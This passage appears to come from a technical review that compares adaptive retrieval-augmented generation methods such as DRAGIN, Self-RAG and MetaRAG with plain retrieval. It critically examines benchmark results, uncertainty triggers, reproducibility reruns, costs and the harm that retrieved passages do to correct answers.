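| SQuAD | 18.4 | 4.8 | 31.2 (always) | 31.8 | 36.0 | 13% |
| TriviaQA | 10.0 | 12.6 | 63.6 (never) | 66.2 | 73.6 | 26% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.2 | 12.6 | 37.4 (always) | 38.4 | 50.0 | 8% |
| HotpotQA | 17.4 | 5.0 | 41.0 (always) | 41.4 | 46.0 | 8% |
| MuSiQue | 5.8 | 6.4 | 10.6 (never) | 10.4 | 16.4 | None |

Good decisions about when to retrieve could add 10 points or more on each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Over all six datasets, the uncertainty measures gained only 6.0 of the 49.4 points available, or 12%.

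Even 12% is an overestimate, because the researchers chose the best of 27 measures separately for each dataset by its score on the test questions. None of the five measures they examine most closely gains more than 6% of the available points when the same measure is used for all six datasets. The differences are also small for samples of this size. The 1.6-point gain on Natural Questions is eight answers out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about two points.

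Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures consistently outperform constant retrieval. The best measure beat constant retrieval on all six datasets, but on four of them it searched for 96–99% of the questions, which is almost the same as always searching. It skipped a substantial share of searches only on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

### Measuring self-knowledge directly

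A system can answer well for reasons unrelated to its trigger, so the researchers also tested self-knowledge, the ability to tell which questions the model can answer without help. They measured it with ROC-AUC (Zhang and Pei's AUROC). Here it shows how well a method ranks the questions the model can answer alone above those it can't. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a method gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two questions the model can answer alone, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it can't. Pairing each answerable question with each unanswerable one gives four pairs, of which three are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

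The share of correct decisions would be misleading here, because Llama 3.1 8B gets 82% of the SQuAD questions wrong without retrieval. A method that treats every question as unknown is therefore right 82% of the time, even if it can't tell which questions the model can answer. DRAGIN and SeaKR both scored 82% by treating every question as unknown.

The table compares some of the methods. ROC-AUC and the average number of calls per question are shown as ranges over the six datasets. IRCoT alternates reasoning and searching without an uncertainty trigger.

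| | ROC-AUC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | HotpotQA | Model calls | Retriever calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | – | 49.6 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62–0.74 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 37.8 | 41.0 | 1.3–2.0 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.59–0.74 | 51.2 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 41.0 | 1.2–2.0 | 0.2–1.0 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.49–0.71 | 49.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 1.5–5.2 | 0.5–3.6 |
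| FLARE | 0.51–0.62 | 45.0 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 2.1–5.1 | 1.4–4.1 |
| DRAGIN | 0.46–0.58 | 48.0 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 4.1–6.3 | 2.1–3.2 |
| SeaKR | 0.37–0.78 | 40.6 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 9.9–14.6 | 1.0–2.4 |
| Rowen, hybrid | 0.41–0.49 | 49.4 | 65.6 | 44.4 | 35.4 | 53–80 | 6.9–9.5 |
| IRCoT | – | 47.8 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 2.7–4.4 | 2.7–4.4 |

Given one question the model can answer and one it can't, mean entropy ranks them correctly about two times in three. Its scores vary less across datasets than those of any other method in the table, and it is among the methods that need the least compute. SeaKR, which uses hidden states, scored higher on SQuAD (0.77) and TriviaQA (0.78), but it scored only 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where its confidence estimates tended to be higher for questions the model got wrong. Rowen's hybrid scored slightly below chance on every dataset. That could happen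 if the software applied its inconsistency score in the wrong direction, but reversing the score would give at most 0.59.

Rowen's accuracy also calls for caution. On Natural Questions, its answers contained the reference answer 49.4% of the time but matched it exactly only 0.2% of the time. They must therefore have been long, and long answers inflate containment scores.

By the study's count, the uncertainty measures need at most two model calls, one to answer alone and one to answer with passages. That count seems to leave out the extra answers the model must sample for lexical similarity. Mean entropy needs no extra samples, so it does use fewer model calls than DRAGIN and SeaKR.

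### Good answers from a poor signal

DRAGIN was the most accurate method on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, but its self-knowledge was close to chance, with a ROC-AUC between 0.46 and 0.58. Its gains most likely come from searching several times with good queries rather than from knowing when to search. It averaged two to three searches per question and, by the study's count, never classified a question as one the model could answer alone.

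IRCoT's results support this explanation. Without any measure of uncertainty, it came within 0.2 points of DRAGIN on 2WikiMultihopQA and beat it by 0.8 on HotpotQA and 0.4 on MuSiQue. Su and colleagues' own experiments, in which the query mattered more than the timing, also support it. The explanation fits TriviaQA less well, because DRAGIN beat IRCoT there by 5.8 points. Repeated searching alone cannot explain that gap, though better queries might.

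The test is also somewhat unfair to DRAGIN. ROC-AUC here measures how well a method predicts whether the model will get a whole question right. DRAGIN decides whether to retrieve at individual words, so it could retrieve at the right moment within an answer and still be poor at predicting which questions the model will get right.

### New datasets and real customers

A developer rarely has labelled questions that match what users will ask. To simulate this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained each uncertainty classifier on one dataset and tested it on the others. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value, but the classifiers became much worse at separating questions the model knew the answer to from those it didn't, and they tended to trigger more searches.

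Transfer was worst between datasets that differ in difficulty. With lexical similarity, a classifier trained on TriviaQA, where the model can answer most questions without searching, skipped necessary searches on SQuAD. Its decisions were right 29% less often than those of a classifier trained on SQuAD, and answer accuracy fell by 20%. In the other direction, a classifier trained on MuSiQue's hard questions made 49% fewer correct decisions on TriviaQA, but answer accuracy fell by only 6%, because needless searches do less harm than missed ones. TARG's thresholds had the same weakness. The uncertainty score may still rank questions as well as before, but the right cut-off depends on how well the model can answer questions on the subject without searching.

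The published systems also lost accuracy when moved between datasets. SeaKR's accuracy fell by 42% when the researchers moved it from TriviaQA to SQuAD, while Adaptive-RAG was the most stable and never lost more than 12%.

The study's last test used 1,659 factual queries from users of a commercial system built by MTS AI, which employs some of the researchers. Annotators rated each answer's usefulness as 0, 0.5 or 1.

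| | Average usefulness | Searches per query |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.442 | 0 |
| Mean entropy | 0.601 | 0.42 |
| SAR (entropy weighted by each word's relevance) | 0.728 | 0.91 |
| All measures combined | 0.732 | 0.93 |
| Always search | 0.736 | 1 |
| Ideal chooser | 0.743 | 0.48 |

Perfect decisions about when to search would have improved usefulness by only 0.007 over searching every time, but with less than half as many searches. The real measures could not cut searches that much without losing usefulness. Combining them all removed 7% of the searches with almost no loss. Mean entropy searched about as often as perfect decisions would have, but it lost 0.135 in usefulness because it skipped the wrong queries. Searching every time is hard to improve on when web results are this good and the model often fails without them.

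### Needing a search and benefiting from one

As in TARG's tests, retrieval does not always help when a model needs it. On Natural Questions, the ideal chooser searches for the 55.4% of questions that the model gets wrong alone, but retrieval corrects the answers to only 16.2% of all questions. A chooser that could also predict which searches would help would reach the same accuracy with less than a third of the searches.

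*Decide Then Retrieve* expresses this as a rule. A system should search only if

P(the passages are right) × P(the model answers correctly from them) > P(the model is right alone)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly without searching, the retriever has a 40% chance of finding the right passage, and the model answers correctly from that passage 70% of the time. If the model never answers correctly from wrong passages, searching gives it a 28% chance of being right, so the system should not search, even though the model is very uncertain. An uncertainty trigger can't identify such cases because it estimates only the model's chance of being right without searching.

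Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured need and benefit separately. In one task, models worked with or without a web search to describe 500 people and things from real chatbot conversations. A judging model scored how factual the descriptions were. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 350 descriptions needed improvement. Searching improved 44% of those and made 32% of the other 150 worse.

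They then trained small networks to predict each quantity from a model's hidden states. Predicting need worked fairly well, and for most models it was more accurate than asking the model whether it needed help. When GPT-OSS-120B followed the network's predictions, it searched on 72% of the items and scored 0.76, the same score as when it searched on every item. When it decided for itself, it searched on 30% and scored 0.72. Predicting benefit was much less reliable, because benefit depends on what the search engine will return and how well the model will use it.

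Uncertainty can also come from conflicting knowledge rather than missing knowledge. Dey and colleagues illustrate the distinction with football coaches, and propose to separate the two cases by measuring how often a fact occurs in the model's training text and the entropy of its competing versions. If a small club's coach is mentioned three times, always by the same name, the count is low and the entropy is zero. If a famous club's coach is mentioned thousands of times, but the mentions are divided among four people, both are high. Dey and colleagues plan to train probes that estimate the two numbers from hidden states in a single pass, which would avoid sampling several answers.

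### Choosing not to search in mathematics

Mathematics is a useful test because a model that fails a problem is rarely missing a fact. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500, a harder set. The model worked step by step with no retrieval, with one search before it started, or with a search tool it could use at any point to look up a formula, definition or similar problem.

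| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 82.1 | 44.2 |
| One search at the start | 75.8 | 42.4 |
| Search when the model chooses | 83.2 | 50.6 |
| Share of problems searched, % | 7.0 | 38.8 |
| Accuracy on problems it did not search | 84.2 | 63.7 |

The model searched more often on harder problems, from 14.0% of the easiest MATH-500 problems to 60.4% of the hardest. It was also more likely to succeed when it chose not to search. It solved 63.7% of the problems where it didn't search, and the totals imply that it solved only about 30% of the rest.

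Shakya and colleagues compare the 63.7% with the 44.2% that the model solved without retrieval, but the first figure covers only the problems that the model left unsearched, while the second covers all of them. On MATH-500, they count 25 searched problems that retrieval helped and 25 that it hurt. Since these cancel out, step-by-step reasoning alone would have solved about 53% of the unsearched problems. Roughly half of the 19.5-point difference therefore reflects easier problems. The other half can't come from retrieved text, because the model retrieved none for these problems. It may come from the different prompt.

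The searches themselves made no net difference on MATH-500. Some clearly helped, such as when the model looked up how to factor x⁴ + 4 and avoided treating it as irreducible. But the model was mostly detecting hard problems, which often require better reasoning rather than more retrieved text.

### Do larger models know their limits better?

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may judge their own knowledge better. *Decide Then Retrieve* has some of the clearest evidence for this. When asked whether each question needed a search, Qwen2.5 7B answered yes for 0.1% of them, although searching would have raised its average exact match from 22.8% to 35.8%. Qwen2.5 72B answered yes for 51.4%. When it searched only for those questions, its exact match was 38.5%, against 38.8% when it always searched. It therefore skipped about half of the searches with little loss in exact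 match, though F1 fell by 1.4 points.

Commercial models can also distinguish questions that clearly need a search from those that clearly don't. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from November 2025, after the models they tested were trained. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions and often declined to answer instead, although it was right in 38 of the 39 cases when it searched.

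The wording of some questions hinted that the model needed to look something up. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1 on how well they acted on gaps in their knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. Even without a cue, they did much better than a model that ignores its gaps. However, most practical questions fall between the two types tested, textbook facts and very recent news.

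Leading models differ widely in when they search on ordinary requests. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four of them. For each model, they reran the prompts on which it had searched, this time with search turned off, and had a judging model rate factuality on a scale up to 5.

| | Prompts searched, % | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search |
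|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Differences in knowledge can hardly explain why search rates range from 14% to 83%. Some of the variation comes from instructions, since OpenAI's o4-mini went from 634 searches to 478 when given GPT-5.3-chat's search instructions. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, because the models scored highest on the prompts they left unsearched. But those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers did not test whether searching would have improved the answers. The results for searched prompts are more informative. GPT-5.3-chat seldom searched and its factuality rose by 0.69 when it did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on most prompts and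 its factuality fell by 0.12.

The results for GPT-5.5, the strongest model that Wu and colleagues tested, give the reply little support. On the task of describing people and things, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 when it never searched and 0.86 when it always searched. When it decided for itself, it searched on 32% of the items and scored 0.85, the same as when it never searched. Choosing the better of the results with and without searching for each item would have given 0.94. That figure overstates what better decisions could achieve, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and the better of two results is partly luck.

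Studies of confidence outside retrieval don't show a steady improvement with size either. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that Qwen 7B checked its own answers more reliably than Qwen 1.5B, but also more reliably than a DeepSeek model of about its own size. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success on coding tasks, and only the Claude models got better across versions at predicting which tasks they would solve. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that, for agents that take up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

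A larger model may be more useful for judging a smaller one. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 72B predicted whether Llama 3 70B's answers were right better than Llama did itself, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. If models can judge their own knowledge little better than other models can, a separate helper is at less of a disadvantage than the designers of uncertainty triggers assume.

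Training may matter more than size. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence p, between 0 and 1, after each answer. The reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when the model states p = q. The share of wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

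The trained model was then tested on 500 questions from each of five datasets, searching when its confidence was low. It averaged 41.6% exact match with searches on 48% of questions, compared with 28.4% for always searching and 32.7% for DRAGIN, which searched on 77%. Without the training, the same prompt gave 21.8%. The search trigger probably accounts for only part of the improvement, and the training probably made the answers themselves better as well. On Natural Questions, exact match rose from 29.2% without retrieval to 52.4%, with searches on only 25% of the questions. For the searches alone to produce that gain, nearly every one would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

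## How the methods compare with plain retrieval, and what they cost on clean inputs

A method can work well even with a weak trigger, as DRAGIN does, so it is more practical to test whether the whole method beats plain retrieval. Most of the favorable scores come from researchers testing their own method, often against their own versions of competing methods. When other people compare the methods under equal conditions, the advantage over plain retrieval usually shrinks, and sometimes plain retrieval does better.

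### RAGLAB retrains Self-RAG on Llama 3

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) built *RAGLAB*, a software library in which six retrieval methods share one retriever and one copy of Wikipedia. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B twice on Self-RAG's published training data, once with the reflection tokens and once with all special tokens removed. They used the model with tokens for Self-RAG and the model without them for everything else, including a baseline that never searches. They repeated this with Llama 3 70B. Each test used 500 questions, with ten passages per search for most benchmarks and five for the two long-form ones.

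The table gives accuracy for six of the ten benchmarks, with FActScore for biographies. "Self-RAG" means the default setting, in which the model's own tokens trigger searches.

| | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | ARC-Challenge | PubHealth | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B:** no retrieval | 25.6 | 68.0 | 20.6 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 55.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 38.8 | 64.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 83.7 |
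| Self-RAG | 35.6 | 56.4 | 21.0 | 58.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| Self-RAG, search off | 14.8 | 31.4 | 11.2 | 58.0 | 68.4 | 29.0 |
| **70B:** no retrieval | 25.6 | 76.4 | 27.8 | 90.4 | 77.2 | 70.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 39.6 | 73.6 | 33.8 | 89.4 | 75.2 | 84.8 |
| Self-RAG | 48.8 | 77.4 | 40.6 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 77.1 |
| Self-RAG, search off | 30.0 | 76.6 | 30.8 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 65.0 |

With the 8B model, plain retrieval helped on PopQA's rare facts but hurt on ARC-Challenge and PubHealth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that retrieval hurts on multiple-choice questions because the candidate answers are already listed, and a passage can draw the model toward the wrong one.

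The 8B version of Self-RAG scored 58.0% on ARC-Challenge, 19.4 points below the model trained without reflection tokens, even though its ability to decline to search should help on such questions. It scored the same with search switched off, so bad passages cannot have caused the loss. It beat plain retrieval on only two of the ten benchmarks, PubHealth and 2WikiMultihopQA. In the original experiments with Llama 2 7B, Self-RAG beat the equivalent baseline on ARC-Challenge by 1.5 points.

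With the 70B model, the loss on ARC-Challenge nearly vanished, and Self-RAG beat plain retrieval on nine of the ten benchmarks. Plain retrieval scored 7.7 points higher on the tenth, biographies. Zhang and colleagues overstate these results when they write that Self-RAG significantly outperformed the other methods on ten benchmarks. Plain retrieval did better on biographies, and the 70B model that never searched did slightly better than Self-RAG on ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

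FLARE did worse, scoring below plain retrieval on eight of the ten benchmarks at both model sizes. Most of the gaps were three points or less, but on PubHealth it scored 24.4 points lower with the 8B model and 17.2 points lower with the 70B.

### Size, training and answer length

Zhang and colleagues trained the two model sizes differently, so their results don't establish that larger models can learn reflection tokens without losing anything. They updated every weight of the 8B model. For the 70B model they used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights in a compressed 4-bit form and trains small added matrices. QLoRA usually changes a model less, so it may have protected what the 70B model already knew. An 8B model trained with QLoRA would help separate the effect of size from that of training method, but they did not train one.

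Full training alone can't explain the 8B model's loss, because the baseline was fully trained too. The cause must be the tokens, something else that changed when the researchers removed them, or the form of the answers. The StrategyQA results suggest that the form matters. StrategyQA's answers are one word, so most methods have the same accuracy and F1. The 8B Self-RAG model with search off had an accuracy of 47.2% and an F1 of 10.2%, so it often surrounded the word with other text. Some of the 19.4 points lost on ARC-Challenge may therefore be due to answers in the wrong format rather than lost knowledge.

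Answer length also affects the 70B result that looks best for Self-RAG. On PopQA, Self-RAG had an accuracy of 48.8% but an F1 of only 17.1%, while plain retrieval had 39.6% and 39.0%. F1 can fall that far below accuracy only if long answers count as correct when they include the right name. This inflates Self-RAG's accuracy, so its true lead on PopQA is probably less than 9.2 points. The prompts probably contributed to the difference in length, because only the one for plain retrieval includes an instruction to answer "more succinctly and professionally".

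The PopQA lead of 46 questions out of 500 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 90.0% and 90.4% on ARC-Challenge is only two questions and could be. Zhang and colleagues also chose the questions in order rather than at random.

### MetaRAG's lead shrinks

MetaRAG retrieves, answers, and then decides whether to keep its answer by comparing it with one from a small expert model. If the two are not similar enough, the main model checks for missing evidence or faulty reasoning, then searches again or revises its answer, for up to five rounds. In *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková (2026) reran MetaRAG and its baselines with GPT-3.5 on 500 questions from each of two datasets. The table gives the exact-match scores.

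| | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, rerun | 2WikiMultihopQA, original | 2WikiMultihopQA, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 20.0 | 26.4 | 21.6 | 25.6 |
| Plain retrieval | 24.6 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 28.9 |
| FLARE | 29.2 | 33.6 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| IRCoT | 31.4 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 30.6 |
| MetaRAG | 37.8 | 34.2 | 42.8 | 33.4 |

MetaRAG's lead over plain retrieval fell from 13.2 points to 3.4 on HotpotQA and from 24.0 to 4.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, because MetaRAG scored lower and the baselines scored higher. FLARE's lead on 2WikiMultihopQA also fell, from 9.4 points to 0.9. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková conclude that MetaRAG still outperforms every baseline. This is true for exact match, but FLARE and IRCoT both beat it by about a point in F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

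The original scores may still be correct. OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 before the rerun, and Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková had to reconstruct the baselines' prompts and code, the sample of questions, and the details of how two retrievers were combined, because MetaRAG's designers had not released them. But a lead that depends so heavily on unpublished choices is weak evidence for a method.

The original threshold no longer suited the model either. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA made the system accept more first answers. Searches fell from 2.8 to 1.2 per question, and exact match rose from 33.4% to 38.1%. These figures somewhat overstate the gain, because the researchers compared thresholds on the test questions.

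MetaRAG is also expensive. On HotpotQA, it made about 15 model calls per question, compared with one for plain retrieval, and answering the 500 questions cost $37.66 instead of $1.30. The paper lists 30,064 tokens and 48 seconds "per request", but these are probably totals per question, because that many tokens would not fit in the model's 16,000-token window. Plain retrieval took half a second.

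Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková also tested SIM-RAG, which uses a small trained critic to decide when to stop searching. With Llama 3.3 70B, adding a re-ranker based on a language model raised MetaRAG's exact match on HotpotQA from 41.5% to 46.7% but lowered SIM-RAG's from 43.1% to 18.7%. They suggest that the critic had learned to judge one retriever's results and failed when the order of the passages changed.

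### Self-RAG and DRAGIN as other people's baselines

Researchers who propose a new method have an incentive to make it look good, but less incentive to favor plain retrieval over an older adaptive method. Their results are therefore a useful check on how Self-RAG and DRAGIN compare with plain retrieval, provided these older methods worked properly in their experiments.

Adaptive retrieval is often no better than plain retrieval. In *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026), Self-RAG beat plain retrieval on Natural Questions, with 44.0% exact match against 38.2%, but lost on the other five datasets. On PopQA, it scored 22.0% against 37.6%. On StrategyQA, it scored 0.4%, although guessing yes or no would give about 50%, so the answers must have been in a form the scoring rejected. The same problem may have lowered its other scores. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it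 scored lower than plain retrieval on exact match but higher on F1.

*IntrAgent* (Ma, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested DRAGIN with seven models on 315 questions about supplied scientific papers. DRAGIN scored 42.5–46.9%, while plain retrieval scored 58.4–64.3%, depending on the model and the retriever. The runs on closed models such as GPT-4.1 cannot have used DRAGIN's original trigger, which relies on attention weights. But the gap was just as large with Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public (45.4% against 59.2–61.4%). Ma and colleagues ran the baselines with default settings unless they specified otherwise. DRAGIN's designers chose its settings for questions about Wikipedia, whereas these questions were about details in a single paper, such as a laser's wavelength.

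Another comparison is more favorable to adaptive methods. *BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) tested every method with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the same retriever and the same answer prompt, on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives F1 scores.

| | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | PopQA | Average of six | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 37.8 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 100 |
| Plain retrieval | 55.9 | 68.1 | 32.4 | 51.4 | 2,820 |
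| Adaptive-RAG | 57.5 | 75.1 | 32.4 | 53.8 | 3,590 |
| CRAG | 57.3 | 70.9 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 4,970 |
| Several searches every time | 58.8 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 55.5 | 6,350 |
| Pu's method | 60.2 | 71.6 | 41.0 | 57.2 | 3,890 |

Adaptive-RAG beat plain retrieval by 2.4 points on average and used 27% more tokens, while CRAG beat it by 3.9 points and used 76% more. On TriviaQA, however, every method that used retrieval scored below the model without retrieval. Adaptive-RAG recovered most of the points that plain retrieval lost there. Plain retrieval also lost points on PopQA, and Adaptive-RAG recovered none of those.

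Pu's table also lists Self-RAG, with an average of 35.3%. That figure comes from a prompted imitation of Self-RAG's rule for searching again, not the trained model, so it isn't evidence about Self-RAG itself.

### Fixed pipelines and agents that decide for themselves

Companies often face a simpler choice, between a fixed pipeline and an agent that runs its own searches. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on financial questions, an English-grammar forum, claims to check against Wikipedia (the FEVER dataset) and Natural Questions. The fixed pipeline had a router to decide whether to search, a query rewriter and a re-ranker. The agent decided for itself when to search, rewrite the query or answer.

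The test of when to search used, for each collection, 500 queries that belonged to it and 500 that GPT-4o wrote to be off-topic. The router compared each new query with stored examples of both kinds. It found 95.1% of the financial queries that needed a search, and the agent found 97.7%. Results for grammar were similar. On FEVER, the router found 84.4% and the agent only 49.3%.

The agent scored low on FEVER mainly because it failed to search for about half of the claims it was supposed to check. Its recall of 49.3% and F1 of 64.6% imply a precision of about 94%, so nearly all of its searches were appropriate. Ferrazzi and colleagues instead attribute the low score to frequent unnecessary searches. The agent may have skipped searches because models can sometimes judge general factual claims from memory, but the test does not record whether its judgments were right.

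The agent rewrote queries better than the pipeline did. On a 100-point measure of how highly the relevant documents ranked, it averaged 55.6, against 52.8 for the pipeline and 50.3 for the original queries. But it was worse at improving on a poor first search. On two datasets, the pipeline's re-ranker and rewriting raised the score from 45.5 to 49.5, while the agent scored 43.9. The agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half the documents it then found were ones it had already found.

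On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend combining the two, with the agent choosing and wording the searches and a re-ranker sorting the results. They did not compare the accuracy of the two systems' final answers, so the study doesn't show whether the extra tokens and time improve them.

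### How often retrieval damages answers now

An adaptive method can only prevent damage that plain retrieval would do, so the room for improvement depends on how much damage remains. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) measured this damage for two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode turned off, using about 2,000 questions per dataset. The passages came from either a small pool of candidates supplied with each question, which usually contains the answer, or an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows the effect of giving the models five passages. The last column gives damaged answers as a share of those the model got right without retrieval.

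| | No retrieval | Five passages | Repaired | Damaged | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 7% |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 24% |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 23% |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 23.7 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 2.1 | 9% |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 23.7 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 35% |
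| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 34.8 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 36% |

Both settings use the same questions and the same 8B model, so the passages must account for the difference. The damage was about four times as large with the harder Wikipedia search as with the pools. The larger model was no better at keeping its right answers. It also had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so retrieval did not help it on average.

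Dong and colleagues then tested a gate that retrieves when the model's confidence in its unaided answer is low. They compared it with the best simple policy that reads no more passages on average, such as retrieving one passage for every question or for a random half of them. With a budget of half a passage per question, the gate scored higher in all seven of their settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With a budget of one passage or more, it gained almost nothing on the pools, and its largest gain was 5.1 points, for the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages. The model must also answer unaided first, which takes nearly as long as answering from one passage, so the gate saves time only if it skips most searches.

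Other studies report that good passages do much more harm. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave Qwen2.5 7B a passage containing the answer string and found that the model missed 41.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage. With ordinary search results, it missed 51.2% of them. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, GPT-4o changed 37.8% of its 74 correct answers when given clean passages.

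Pandey's figure is probably too high for most uses. The models ran in compressed 4-bit form, exact-match scoring counted right answers with extra words as wrong, and a passage can contain the answer string without being about the question. The standard prompt also included an instruction to answer from the context, which caused much of the harm in *In RAG We Trust?*. But when Pandey tested a prompt that allowed a 3-billion-parameter model to use its own knowledge, its score rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%, well below the 19.5% it reached without passages.

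In medicine, retrieval seems to make little difference to many models. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested five open models on ten datasets, with four collections to retrieve from. On three multiple-choice exams, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8% without retrieval and 77.3–80.9% with it. The 70B version averaged 86.4% without and 82.3–86.9% with. Both scored lowest when retrieving from a set of questions and answers from a patient forum. On open-ended questions, no collection raised any model's average score for overlap with the reference answer by more than 1.2 points.

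Stronger commercial models show a similar pattern of small benefits, with less sign of damage. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026), retrieval raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 76.1% to 82.6% but did not significantly change GPT-5 mini's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. *IRB* reports that reasoning models handle wrong passages significantly better than other models. Convincing falsehoods can still mislead them. In *RAGStress*, which included Claude Opus 4.6, false or contradictory statements in the collection lowered accuracy by 10 to 71 points, while irrelevant material and mistyped numbers lowered it by at most about 10 points.

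### Bad passages, training and skipped searches

An adaptive method can do worse than an unaided model or plain retrieval because it reads bad passages, its training damaged the model, or it skips a search it needed. Zhang and colleagues ran Self-RAG with search off, always on and on demand, so each effect can be estimated by subtracting scores. The effect of training is the score with search off minus the score of the model trained without tokens. The effect of passages is the score with search always on minus the score with search off, and the effect of skipping is the score with search on demand minus the score with search always on.

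| | Training | Passages | Skipping searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ARC-Challenge | −19.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −19.4 |
| 8B, PubHealth | −7.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −8.2 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | −36.6 | +30.4 | −5.4 | −11.6 |
| 70B, ARC-Challenge | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 70B, PopQA | +4.4 | +15.2 | +3.6 | +23.2 |
| 70B, Biographies | −5.5 | +19.0 | −6.9 | +6.6 |

These are net changes over whole benchmarks, so corrected answers partly offset newly wrong ones, and the change attributed to training includes any effect of answer format. Even so, the 8B model's losses come almost entirely from training. Adding passages recovered most of the loss on TriviaQA, which would have looked like a success for retrieval if the researchers had only compared Self-RAG with and without passages.

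Bad passages are the main danger for methods that leave the model unchanged. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that a better index can prevent more of the resulting damage than a gate can. Once the passages are good, there is little damage left to prevent, but a method that guards against bad passages need not reduce accuracy. Chain-of-Note, for instance, slightly raised exact match when every passage was relevant.

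Damage from training is easy to miss because it persists even when retrieval is switched off at the right moment. A developer can detect it by testing the fine-tuned model without search on questions the original model answered correctly. FLARE, DRAGIN and CRAG avoid this risk because they don't require fine-tuning the model that answers.

Skipping searches lowered the 70B model's score on biographies by 6.9 points, and the agent in Ferrazzi and colleagues' test left half of the FEVER claims unchecked. Most signals predicted a model's mistakes poorly in the comparison of 35 methods, so any system that skips many searches will skip some that it needed. Lowering the threshold for a search reduces these errors, but only by bringing the system closer to searching every time.

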